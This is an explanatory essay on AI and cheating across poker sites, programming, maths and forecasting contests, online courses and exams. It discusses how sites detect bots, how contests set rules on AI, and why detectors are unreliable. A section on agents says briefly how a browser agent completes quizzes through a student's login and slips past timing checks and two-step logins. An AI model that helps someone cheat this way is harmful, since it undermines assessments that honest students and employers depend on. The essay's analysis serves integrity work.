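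In March 2026, general-purpose AI models were much weaker at poker than GTO Wizard's program. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company, had each model play 5,000 hands against it. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands. GPT-4, which was almost three years older, lost 136, about twice as much as a player who folds whenever possible. GPT-5.3 took 446 hours and cost $1,041 to play its 5,000 hands, or over five minutes and 21 cents a hand. With a $1 big blind, a strong professional earns about $5 per hundred hands, while running the model for a hundred hands would have cost about $21.

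Within two months, Li and colleagues had narrowed the gap by giving GPT-5.5 written guidance from expert players, supplying only the parts that applied to the hand in progress. Its losses to the same program fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per hundred hands. These tests used a nearly perfect opponent, so a model that loses in them might still beat amateurs. An AI model can also write a bot that then plays each hand for almost no money. In Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues' *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, AI models wrote poker bots, which played each other at tables of six.

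Developers can compare their models without entering human games. Google, for example, held an AI-only tournament in early 2026, which it announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*.

### Bots and real-time assistance

Poker sites forbid players from letting a bot play for them and from using real-time assistance, meaning software or charts that advise a player during a hand. GGPoker's terms, quoted in Patrickson's *AI Poker Bots*, cover both: "Any decision made at the poker table must be made solely by you". Patrickson writes for a site that earns commission from poker rooms, but the rooms wrote the terms.

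Players may study as much as they like between sessions. Most serious students use solvers, programs that calculate near-equilibrium play, and Brown says that professionals now all train with bots. This makes detection harder, since an honest professional who has spent years memorising a solver's answers will tend to play like a solver.

In October 2026 GGPoker went further and banned all third-party software at its tables. The ban covers programs such as PokerTracker 4 and Holdem Manager 3, which players had long used to display statistics about their opponents (Patrickson, *GGPoker Third-Party Software Ban*). PokerNews' *Online Poker Players on GGPoker Can No Longer Use a HUD* (2026) describes the ban as a response to a "superuser" scandal, in which someone could see other players' cards, so bots weren't the immediate reason. Still, the ban should make bots easier to police, because the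 site only has to detect that a helper program is running, without working out what it does. Chess organisers gain the same advantage by banning phones from the playing hall.

### What sites look for

A poker site can see every player's cards, including folded hands, so it has far more evidence than an opponent who suspects a bot. But a single hand rarely shows whether an account is a bot. The equilibrium strategy may be to bluff with a certain hand 30% of the time and fold it otherwise, so a person or a bot using a solver could make either choice. Investigators therefore have to compare how often an account makes each choice over thousands of hands.

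Comparing accounts can reveal more than examining each one alone. Several strangers might play extremely well, but they are unlikely to make the same odd mistakes with the same cards. Linking accounts also enlarges the sample. A hundred accounts with 6,000 hands each provide little evidence individually, but together they have 600,000 hands, slightly more than the professional in the example above needed.

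Sites combine this with technical data. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) describes a project that used players' decisions, internet addresses, hardware fingerprints and click timing to identify bots. The early results were promising, but the company cancelled the project because nobody could predict how well the finished product would work. According to Patrickson, PokerStars said in 2023 that tracking mouse clicks had helped it expose some bots that played without human help. Tracking clicks is less useful against real-time assistance, because a person makes the clicks.

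Payment records can show that several accounts send their winnings to the same person, and identity checks make it harder, though not impossible, to open those accounts. The Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board's *Exclusion List* (2026) includes a man who, with one other person, created or used 27 accounts on a gambling platform with other people's personal details. Another of the board's entries concerns nine such accounts. Neither entry mentions poker or bots, but a bot farm also needs other people's identities to open many accounts. Some sites do little checking, and Coinspeaker's *CoinPoker Review 2026* reports that CoinPoker requires no identity verification for standard accounts.

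### Bans and refunds

Several sites have announced how many accounts they closed and how much they paid back. Payment Expert's *Firm but fair partypoker terminates 277 bot accounts* (2019) reports that partypoker used a fraud team trained by former professionals. A press release from 888poker (2024) groups bots with real-time assistance. European Business Magazine describes a January 2026 case in which Martin Zamani exposed a bot farm on social media and an unnamed site banned 98 linked accounts within hours.

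| Site | Accounts closed | Returned to players | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| partypoker, announced April 2019 | 277 | $735,000 | $2,650 |
| 888poker, during 2023 | 161 | $362,893 | $2,250 |
| Unnamed site, January 2026 | 98 | $156,446 | $1,600 |

888poker divided its refunds among 4,068 players, an average of $89 each. Few people would investigate a bot farm to recover $89, so the site or an unusually determined player has to do most of that work.

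*WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025) describes a 2025 case in which a WPT Global player, known on a forum as bob19123, identified more than 130 suspected bots over four months and repeatedly sent the site evidence. WPT Global eventually banned many of them and confiscated their funds. It paid him a reward of about $3.85 per bot, roughly $500 in total, but did not reimburse his own losses. He published his account after months of delays, and a representative replied on the forum that refunds typically take three months or more.

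In 2019, Americas Cardroom's network let players vote on a policy for reimbursing victims of bots. Its representative announced the policy and named eight disabled accounts in *Important annoucnement from WPN*. Refunds for other kinds of cheating may work differently. *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M* (Conneller, 2026) reports that the site refused refunds in October 2026 in a malware case that may have cost players up to $4 million.

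A ban hurts some cheats far more than others. Card Player reported in 2025 that GGPoker may refuse to let players it has banned online enter the live World Series of Poker. A well-known professional could lose much of his career as a result, but a bot farm loses only some accounts and the money in them.

### What the numbers leave out

The number of bans depends on both how many bots there are and how well the site detects them. 888poker's 161 closures could mean that it had about 170 bots and caught nearly all of them, or had 2,000 and missed most. Chess.com publishes the share of active users whose accounts it closes for cheating, which was 0.52% in January 2026 according to its *Fair Play Update*. Poker sites usually announce only the number of accounts closed and the money returned, and no site publishes the share of bots it misses.

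WPT Global's security staff have said that automated systems find more than 99% of the problems they identify. That figure excludes bots that nobody identified, so the site could still be missing most of them. In *How WPT Global and A5 Labs Ensure Game Integrity in Online Poker*, a representative accepts that the site can't guarantee it has no bots, but argues that people who try to use them will lose money and get caught. This is hard to take on trust because bob19123 kept finding suspected bots for four months.

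Poker sites could estimate how many bots they miss by comparing their own detections with players' reports. Suppose a site's system finds 200 bots, players working separately find 100, and 40 are on both lists. The system caught 40% of the bots that players found. If it caught the same share of all bots, there were about 500 in total, and 240 of them escaped both searches. This would probably be an underestimate, because blatant bots are likely to appear on both lists and careful ones on neither.

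The site would first have to check the players' reports, because many are wrong. After 368 players on Americas Cardroom were accused in a forum report in 2024, the company's chief executive said it had already reviewed them all and cleared over half, according to a statement quoted by the app company Pokerrrr. In October 2026, forum users flagged 2,587 accounts at a site called QQPK, which banned 724 of them, or 28%, in its first sweep. The rest may include both innocent players and bots the site hadn't yet confirmed. Players also investigate real-time assistance. Richards describes a group in Michigan who spent weeks running solver-based checks on a successful rival's play. The rival denied cheating, and another professional pointed out that some of the results didn't match those of a real offender.

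### Fees from bots

Poker sites earn money through the rake, a fee they take from pots or tournament entries. Bots pay it like everyone else and can play all day, so a site that removes them gives up income. A bot ring described in a 2020 leak played on 50 sites, won $3 million and got $675,000 of its fees back through loyalty schemes, according to *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site?*, a page by SEON, which sells fraud detection. If the sites returned 30% of fees, the bots had paid $2.25 million and the sites kept about $1.6 million.

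But the $3 million in winnings came from other players, many of whom would otherwise have kept playing with that money and paying fees. Whether a site profits from bots therefore depends on whether the losing players deposit more money or leave. Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024) quotes the Bloomberg reporter Kit Chellel's warning that without hobbyists, professionals would have nobody to profit from and sites would lose their rake. A large site that expects to operate for another decade has a good reason to remove bots, but a small site that needs customers immediately may not.

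*The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker*, a Bloomberg investigation (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024), describes a group of Russian students who built a poker bot known as "the brain". In 2012 and 2013, the bot beat university teams' programs in a computer poker contest. The students let partners run it in return for a share of the winnings, an arrangement that players called Bot Farm Corporation. As users complained, sites began removing bots to protect their business, and the group later sold the software to anyone who wanted it.

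The founders then started Deeplay, a company that sells bots to poker sites. These "liquidity bots" keep tables busy when too few people are online, because customers who find empty tables tend to leave. Chellel told Bloomberg's podcast that some private poker clubs invited bots. One of the founders defended the business by saying they were in "a capitalism game".

Busy tables benefit people who want a game at four in the morning. A club could use bots to fill tables openly by labelling them, as the chess site Lichess does, and letting players decide whether to sit down. A club that hides its bots because customers would refuse to play them is taking their money by deception. If the bots win, the club's operators also profit from the cheating they are supposed to prevent.

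The iPoker network stated that it closes every account its security team finds to be a bot, regardless of how much the account has paid in fees (rake), according to GosuGamers' *iPoker releases additional statement to players regarding bot inquiries*. Outsiders can't verify this, because they don't know which accounts the team suspected and left open.

### What regulators require

Britain's Gambling Commission requires the sites it licenses to take measures to deter, prevent and detect cheating between players, to keep records for investigations, and to monitor whether the measures work. The commission therefore has grounds to act against a site that ignores bots, but players don't see the results. Many sites are licensed elsewhere. WPT Global is licensed in Curaçao, according to Card Player's *WPT Global Poker Review for 2026*, and CoinPoker is licensed in Anjouan, an island in the Comoros.

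A regulator could directly measure how well a poker site detects bots by secretly entering its own. If it entered 50 and the site found 30 within a month, the site's detection rate would be 60%. The test would need to include bots as good as those on the market, since a site might catch every crude bot and miss the rest. The regulator would also have to refund anyone its bots beat.

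## Programming, mathematics and forecasting contests

Chess organisers and poker sites mostly deal with AI that passes for a person. Programming, mathematics and forecasting contests also attract AI systems that compete openly, because AI companies want the publicity and organisers are curious how well they will do. Organisers treat these systems in very different ways, mostly because their contests have different purposes.

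A contest that selects people, such as for a job or a national team, has to show what each of them can do alone. A contest meant to train people works only if they do the exercises themselves. But a company that runs a contest to get good answers, such as a better delivery schedule, has little reason to care whether a person or a program found them.

### The rules on Codeforces and AtCoder

Codeforces and AtCoder are websites where people solve programming problems in timed contests, usually at home, and earn ratings like those in chess. OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, reached a rating of 1807 in simulated Codeforces contests and outperformed 93% of competitors, according to The Decoder. In response, Codeforces founder Mike Mirzayanov wrote that participants may not use AI to solve problems in rated rounds, even if they take part out of competition. They may still use it to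 practise, and Codeforces' *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024) also lets them use it to translate problem statements.

The Japanese contest site AtCoder first restricted AI only in its beginners' contests. It explained in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI* that it wanted to protect people who still worked as they had before AI, and to make it easy for participants to tell whether they were breaking the rules. For its hardest series, the AtCoder Grand Contest, it relied on problems that AI could not solve. This stopped working at the 73rd contest. The administrator, who posts as maroonrk, apologised but kept the contest rated, because AI had not been against the rules and banning it afterwards seemed unfair.

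AtCoder then extended the ban to the Grand Contest. In *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC*, it also banned AI code completion, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types, because it could not draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable suggestions, and a programmer might get a sophisticated one without asking for it.

In AtCoder's heuristic contests, participants compete to find the best solution they can to a problem with no known perfect answer, for example in logistics or factory scheduling. In *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC*, AtCoder welcomed AI as a tool and banned only the automatic generation and selection of large numbers of programs. Participants could ask a chatbot for code, run it and ask for improvements, but could not automate this cycle.

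AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) reports that by July 2026 some ordinary chat services had started to write a program, test it and improve it repeatedly on their own when given a standard prompt. A participant could therefore break the rule by accident. In August AtCoder dropped the distinction and banned AI from its short heuristic contests, with a few exceptions. Its *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) gives two reasons: participants' own reasoning was mattering less and less to the results, and people who paid for expensive AI plans could get better models and more attempts.

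AtCoder's new ban on AI in heuristic contests still allows code completion from three named products, even though its other contests forbid it. AtCoder argues that heuristic solutions need much more code, and that completion tools do little extended reasoning about how to approach a problem. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on completion tools staying that limited, and chat services once had the same limit but no longer do.

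AtCoder plans separate "Human Only" and "With AI" divisions for long heuristic contests, which can last two weeks. A sponsor that wants a better factory schedule can look at the AI division, and one that wants to hire a programmer can look at the human-only division. AtCoder is also considering an official AI service with the same allowance for everyone, once AI is cheap enough, so that rich participants can't buy an advantage. It doesn't want to keep tightening its bans because it expects that few people will write large amounts of code without AI. If that happens, a human-only ranking will still measure a skill, but fewer employers will need that skill.

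### Machines outside the ranking

An OpenAI model openly competed in the heuristic division of AtCoder's 2025 world finals in Tokyo, in a "Humans vs AI" match. It led for most of the ten hours but finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) reports scores of about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for the model, a margin of 9.5%.

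A year later, OpenAI's system won easily, although the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem that was supposed to favour people. Dębiak guessed that the humans would have needed at least a few more days to match it. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that the system then won the algorithm division, solving all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

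The finalists lost only a bonus because of these victories. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) describes the AI's entry as an exhibition match and lists a first prize of 1,000,000 yen, with another 600,000 yen for a human winner who also beat the AI. OpenAI sponsored the event and received two joke awards for "humanity surrenders".

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which university teams of three share one computer, also kept AI out of its ranking. At its 2025 World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. CPHOF (2025), a database of programming contests, lists St. Petersburg State University as the champion with 11 solved. Google's Gemini solved 10 in a combined 677 minutes, which Google DeepMind (2025) estimated would have placed it second.

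The AI systems competed under slightly different conditions from the students. An official judge marked OpenAI's submissions alongside the human ones (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025), but OpenAI used two models. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. Gemini competed remotely and started ten minutes after the students. Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI's system could run code but had no internet access. The organisers left the AI systems unranked, so they did not have to decide how much computing power is equivalent to a team of three students.

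In mathematics, the dispute was over publicity. The International Mathematical Olympiad aims to find and encourage talented school students, who sit its two papers under supervision. In 2025, Gemini solved five of the six problems, and the Olympiad's graders certified that its score merited a gold medal (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*). OpenAI claimed the same score, but former medallists graded its answers outside the official process.

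The organisers had asked AI companies not to overshadow the students, which people close to the event understood as a request to wait a week after the closing ceremony before announcing results. OpenAI announced its result soon after the ceremony and said that an organiser had asked it to wait only until then. Google announced two days later, and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, said the company had held back so that the students could first get the acclaim they deserved. The AI systems were unranked, so no student lost a medal to them, but they could still draw most of the press coverage.

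Contest organisers can quickly lose the option of relying on hard problems to keep AI systems from competing well. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI's system scored in the 49th percentile and just missed a bronze medal. In 2025, its system outscored all but five of the 330 human contestants.

### Secret use of AI

A company that wants publicity has to reveal that its entrant is an AI. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, entered an agent in an AtCoder heuristic contest in May 2025 with the host's permission, and the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people. *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes the system. Sakana AI reports that the agent later won another AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people. Someone who secretly used a similar agent could have achieved the same results under their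 own name.

It is much less clear how many people do this. AtCoder judged in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* that AI use had done little to distort ratings but had spoiled much of the enjoyment, though it published no count of violations. The judgement about ratings may be right for most participants but wrong for the best. If 20 weak participants out of 1,000 secretly submit AI solutions that beat every honest entry, the honest participant who should have come 500th comes 520th and probably doesn't notice, but the one who should have come tenth comes 30th.

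The University of Waterloo withheld the official results of its 2025 Canadian Computing Competition, a contest for school students, because many entrants had submitted code they had not written.

AtCoder can't easily copy the methods used to catch chess cheats. A chess player makes about 40 moves a game, and an investigator can compare each with an engine's choice. A programmer may submit only five or six programs in a round, and there are many good ways to write each one. Identical code from two accounts is suspicious, but AI models can vary their answers. AtCoder says competitive programming relies on participants' consciences, but it has also threatened to block groups that break the rules and to take legal action.

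Finals in a supervised room are much easier to protect than online rounds, and their results could help estimate cheating in the online qualifiers. If 100 people qualify online and 15 of them do far worse in the final than their ratings predict, when nerves and bad luck normally account for 5, then about 10 probably had help online. This estimate would miss anyone who cheats online but doesn't qualify, or who qualifies but doesn't attend the final.

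A separate division for AI probably won't stop many cheats. They want others to believe that they solved the problems themselves, and a good result in a "With AI" division wouldn't give them that. Chess programs have long had their own contests, yet Chess.com still closes more than 100,000 accounts in a typical month.

AtCoder's plan might work better with people who simply like programming with AI. They could do so openly in its heuristic contests until August 2026, but in the short ones they now have to stop using AI, leave or cheat. A separate division would let them compete with AI openly. AtCoder could measure the effect on cheating by running some long contests with both divisions and others with only the human one, then comparing how many violations it finds in the human division. Until someone runs such a test, the case for separate divisions is that they give honest entrants somewhere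 to compete, which is worthwhile even if they don't reduce cheating.

### Contests for practice

Advent of Code, a set of programming puzzles that appears each December, used to rank its fastest solvers on a global leaderboard. In 2023 its creator, Eric Wastl, asked people to wait until the day's leaderboard had filled before letting AI solve puzzles unattended, because "the leaderboards are for human competitors", according to the Wikipedia article *Advent of Code*. He removed the global leaderboard in 2025, after ten years, and the 2026 event doesn't have one either.

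Wastl writes that the leaderboard caused a great deal of stress, that some people attacked the site with floods of traffic, and that many participants wrongly concluded they were bad programmers because others were faster. He doesn't blame AI, though it may have made things worse.

Wastl's solution also works for AI because it removes most of the reward for cheating. Groups of friends or colleagues can still run private leaderboards and decide whether to allow AI. Wastl advises against using AI to solve the puzzles, which he compares to having a friend do your gym workout and hoping to build muscle yourself. Someone who does so anyway mostly harms their own practice. A contest that selects people can't adopt this solution because it needs a ranking.

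Beginners may also practise less if AI users beat them every time. LakeCTF, a computer security contest in which participants break into deliberately weak systems to find hidden text, bans all generative AI, including autocomplete. Its organisers complain in *The no-LLM policy* that the best strategy had become improving one's AI agent rather than learning a branch of security. They also fear that people will stop writing challenges if machines are the ones solving them.

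### Forecasting

Forecasting contests have the weakest reason to exclude machines. Participants give probabilities for outcomes such as an election result or a company's sales, and decision-makers want those probabilities to be accurate. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. A good forecast at a fraction of that price is useful even if an AI made it.

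The forecasting site Metaculus admits people and bots to its main seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, which ended in September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) notes that no AI had won before.

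A high place in the Cup partly rewards persistence, because the leaderboard adds up points over many questions, and bots never stop answering. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of earlier results, reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, ahead of 97% of the field. But it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Most of the people it beat had stopped answering. Persistence doesn't account for the summer result, since the winning bots also beat the people who kept going, but de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is right to compare such results to exhibition matches. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has no obvious motive to play them down.

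Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a draw:

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
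| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On this logarithmic scale, a team's lead on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual outcome and *q* is the probability the other team gave it. A lead of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving the right answer 50% and giving it 41%, while a lead of 0.26 is the difference between 50% and 49.9%.

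Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. This does not prove that the teams were equally good. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could really be about six points better, which is the difference between forecasts of 50% and 47%. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

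Metaculus also runs tournaments only for bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) lists a $50,000 prize pool for each season's main bot tournament, while the autumn 2026 Cup offers $5,000. The separate tournaments let Metaculus compare AI systems with each other. Bot makers don't need to enter the Cup secretly, because it admits bots.

Metaculus still has a reason to know which forecasters are people, because it can only measure bots against human judgement if the human forecasts don't come from bots. De Neufville writes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If Metaculus's professional forecasters do this too, the comparison is between AI alone and people working with AI, and a tie would mean that the people added very little.

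## Exams and online courses

A company that pays for a forecast wants the forecast itself, but an examiner already knows the answers, so a student's answers are useful only as evidence of what that student knows. Universities award degrees based on this evidence. *Making the Most of a Crisis?*, an article from the British think tank HEPI, calls degrees "a proxy for what has been learned". Employers rely on them because they can't examine every applicant themselves.

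When students send AI agents to take their exams, passing becomes weaker evidence that a student knows the material. Suppose 700 of 1,000 students know the material, and 95% of them pass the exam, along with 10% of the other 300. Then 695 students pass, and 96% of those know the material. If half of the 300 instead send an agent that always passes, that share drops to 80%, so employers have less reason to trust the degrees of honest students too. If all 1,000 students send agents, everyone passes and the share is 70%, the same as if the university had held no exam.

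A student who cheats with an ordinary chatbot has to copy the question into it and the answer back out. Anna Mills, who teaches writing at the College of Marin in California, says in *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (MLA Newsletter, 2025) that agents are worse because the student doesn't even need to know what the assignment is about.

### How an agent takes a course

The agent works through the student's login. The student either gives it the password or logs in and hands over the browser. The agent reads the page, an AI model picks the next action, such as selecting the second answer, and the agent carries it out. It repeats these steps until it has submitted the quiz. The course platform receives the same requests from the same account as if the student had clicked.

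In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills describes giving the Comet browser access to a test account on Canvas, where it "jumped right into completing quizzes". She thinks an agent could also do much of her online writing course, even though she asks students to show their drafting process, write about their own experience and discuss readings with each other. In February 2026 the website of a product called Einstein promised that the product would watch a student's lectures, write the papers, join the discussions and take the tests, according to 404 Media.

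Colleges have a few technical defences, but a willing student can get around most of them. CVC recommends that colleges stop giving students Canvas access tokens, which let other software use an account without opening the website. Agents can still use the website through a browser. California's community colleges are also testing two-step logins, which are good at stopping thieves, but a student who wants an agent to get in can approve the login. Blocking agents on the campus network doesn't affect students at home, where most people take online courses.

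Colleges can also check how long students spend on each quiz. An agent that finishes a forty-minute quiz in ninety seconds will stand out, but so will a student who already knew the answers, and an agent can avoid standing out by waiting before it submits.

### Requests to block agents

In October 2025 the Modern Language Association (MLA), which represents American scholars of language and literature, called on educators, lawmakers and course platforms to work together so that institutions could block agents. Mills and Matthew Kirschenbaum, an English professor at the University of Virginia, were on the task force that drafted the statement. They told MLA Newsletter that the release of Comet and of OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, had alarmed both AI enthusiasts and sceptics. Mills accepted that students would still find ways to cheat, but wanted companies to stop making cheating easy and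 cheap and leaving teachers to deal with the results.

The company behind Blackboard, a rival of Canvas, says in *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (February 2026) that no platform, including its own, can reliably detect an agent, "much less block one". It asks AI companies to adopt agent signatures so that platforms could recognise agents and each institution could decide what to allow.

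Blackboard has an interest in saying that no competitor can do better, but McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI*, written for instructors who use another platform, Brightspace, also describes agents' activity as currently undetectable. A platform could probably catch some crude agents, even if it can't detect agents reliably. In an earlier post, Blackboard wrote that genuine prevention requires control of the student's whole network or device. A university whose students bring their own laptops lacks that control, though a school that issues laptops may have it.

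Instructure, which makes Canvas, has done less in public. Mills reports that it marked a user's request to block agents as "Will not consider". An academic senate subcommittee at Foothill College (2025) then recommended that the college and its district jointly request that Canvas detect and block agents and give administrators tools to spot them. CVC took the issue to Instructure's executives and reported in November 2025 that they were "currently grappling with it". Canvas did not respond when 404 Media asked for comment on Einstein.

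Instructure has launched its own agent, which helps teachers build courses and write marking guides, according to TechIntelPro's *Instructure Launches IgniteAI Agent for Canvas LMS* (2026). Wake Forest University's *InstructureCon 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company also announced new identity verification at its 2026 conference. Verifying who owns an account helps against impostors, but it doesn't show whether the owner or an agent is answering the questions.

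AI companies have been inconsistent about students using agents to cheat. In *Perplexity's 31-year-old CEO horrified after seeing a student using his free AI*, Roytburg (2025) reported that Perplexity's chief executive told a student who was cheating with Comet, "Absolutely don't do this". Later the same month, Plagiarism Today's *Perplexity Drops the Academic Integrity Mask* (2025) described Perplexity adverts that encouraged students to cheat with Comet. Soon after Perplexity made Comet free for students, Mills wrote that, as far as she knew, no company offering such agents had shared any steps to prevent this kind of fraud.

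She suggests that the companies could label their agents so that websites can block them, or instruct the agents not to complete work in student accounts. One reader replied to her post that smaller firms would quickly offer the same service using freely available models. That is likely, but many students who would use a free tool already open in their browser won't go looking for an obscure paid one. A refusal by the large companies would therefore still reduce casual cheating, although examiners couldn't trust unsupervised results.

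### Coursework that AI can do

Blocking agents would also not solve the older problem of students asking a chatbot and typing in the answers themselves. In August 2026 a committee at MIT (2026) reported that AI can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs, science problems and programs. The committee reached this judgement after five months of meetings and research, not through a marking experiment.

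MIT has long used problem sets and take-home exams to teach students and to measure what they have learned, and the committee thinks AI weakens them for both purposes. In response, many instructors now give exams more weight or make students write and program in class. The committee warns that this gives students less time to think and less reason to struggle through long problem sets. It prefers oral exams, portfolios built up over a semester, and homework that students then discuss in person.

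A fifteen-minute conversation with each of 300 students takes 75 hours, not counting marking. The committee accepts that its proposals would need more teaching assistants and perhaps smaller classes.

It also asks whether some skills, such as writing complex programs by hand, still need testing. If a department decides they don't, it can let students use AI. MIT's committee rejects a single rule for the whole university, because AI defeats the purpose of some exercises but is part of normal professional practice in others.

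### Why universities are dropping text detectors

Many universities tried to keep assigning essays and catch the AI-written ones with text detectors, which estimate from the wording whether AI wrote a passage. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, contrasts these with the plagiarism checkers he spent a decade building. A plagiarism checker finds the copied source, so a disciplinary panel can compare the two texts, while a detector produces only a number.

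AI detectors can be badly wrong. Goldbach cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers of English. Newer detectors may do better, but a university can't assume that an average error rate applies equally to all its students.

Washington State University cancelled its Turnitin AI detector in February 2026. According to Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, the university had run it on 148,547 pieces of work in one term. Turnitin gives a false-positive rate of 1% to 2%, and at 1% the detector would have wrongly flagged about 1,485 pieces if people had written all of them. Some were presumably AI-written, so the number at that rate would be slightly lower, but the true rate may be higher than 1%.

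Cheating with AI is much more common in coursework than in chess, so a larger share of flags will be correct. Suppose students used AI for 2,000 of 10,000 essays, and a detector catches 80% of those. With a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 1,600 AI-written essays and 80 honest ones, so only 5% of the flagged essays are honest. If the detector wrongly flags 61% of honest essays, as in the test on non-native speakers, 75% of the flagged essays are honest. A flag that is fairly strong evidence against other students could therefore be nearly worthless as evidence against non-native speakers.

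Even the 5% is hard to accept when the penalty is a failed course, because there is no way to tell from the detector's results which 80 students are innocent. At Washington State, a third of the AI cases that reached hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had offered only a detector's result. Some of those students may have cheated, but the boards had no good way to know.

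Detectors also miss students who make a small effort to disguise AI text. Davis notes that tools for making such text seem human are becoming more effective. Detectors are also useless on multiple-choice quizzes, the kind of work agents finish most easily.

Human readers aren't a safe replacement. Davis cites research in which frequent AI users recognised AI writing better than others did, but still had false-positive rates of 4% or more. FE Week's *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds* describes a study in which markers wrongly suspected students, partly because supposed signs of AI, such as superficial answers, are also common in weaker students' work.

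Many universities had turned against AI detectors by October 2026, when AFP reported that American universities were shunning them. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), Yale's teaching centre says it doesn't endorse detectors, and Cornell says they are unlikely to provide a workable solution. The University of Waterloo stopped using Turnitin's detector because it was unreliable and biased against non-native speakers, according to the university's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025). Mashabane's *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026) found that some South African universities had stopped using detectors and that many others refused to treat a result as conclusive.

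The retreat from AI detectors is not complete, and accuracy isn't the only reason for it. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026) reports a dispute over data, in which Turnitin denies the accusations. Some teachers want to keep their detectors. Washington State staff complained in a forum post, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, that the university had cancelled theirs mid-semester without warning. They were particularly worried about online and writing-heavy courses, where they had little other evidence of AI use.

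Universities can instead question the student about the work. *Casework note complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct*, from the OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, advises universities to weigh detector results against other evidence. They may hold a viva, an oral exam about the submitted work, and ask for notes and drafts. They should also allow for how long ago the student wrote the work.

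Goldbach would similarly have universities assess how students develop and defend their work. The defence is probably the stronger part, because an agent that can write an essay can also write plausible earlier drafts, but it can't answer a tutor's questions in person.

### ACCA and the LSAT

Two large testing bodies have returned to in-person exams. One is the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which examines trainee accountants around the world. It allowed remote exams during the pandemic but ended them for most candidates in March 2026. ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, thought cheating methods were outpacing the safeguards, according to *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley. ACCA said AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point".

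In PQ magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, another ACCA executive, Alan Hatfield, cited more general concerns about security "as technology evolves" and wanted to protect the work honest students put into their qualification. Most students already used exam centres. ACCA still allows remote exams for medical needs and in countries where it has no centres.

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which applicants to American law schools take, returned to test centres in August 2026 after a scandal over cheating services in the remote test in mainland China, according to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*. Susan Krinsky of the Law School Admission Council, which runs the test, said that test centres would add protection against "anyone who tries to undermine the integrity of the test". AI wasn't the stated reason for the move, though it may have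 made the council more cautious. A supervised room keeps out both paid human helpers and AI.

The council still allows remote testing for people whose approved medical accommodations a centre can't provide, and for people who live more than 180 miles from one. They face stricter security, and a person watches them in real time. The change affects many others, since roughly 10,400 of the 26,559 people who took the test in August 2025 (39%) did so remotely. The council therefore aimed to have more than 32,000 seats in test centres a year later, about twice as many as it filled that August.

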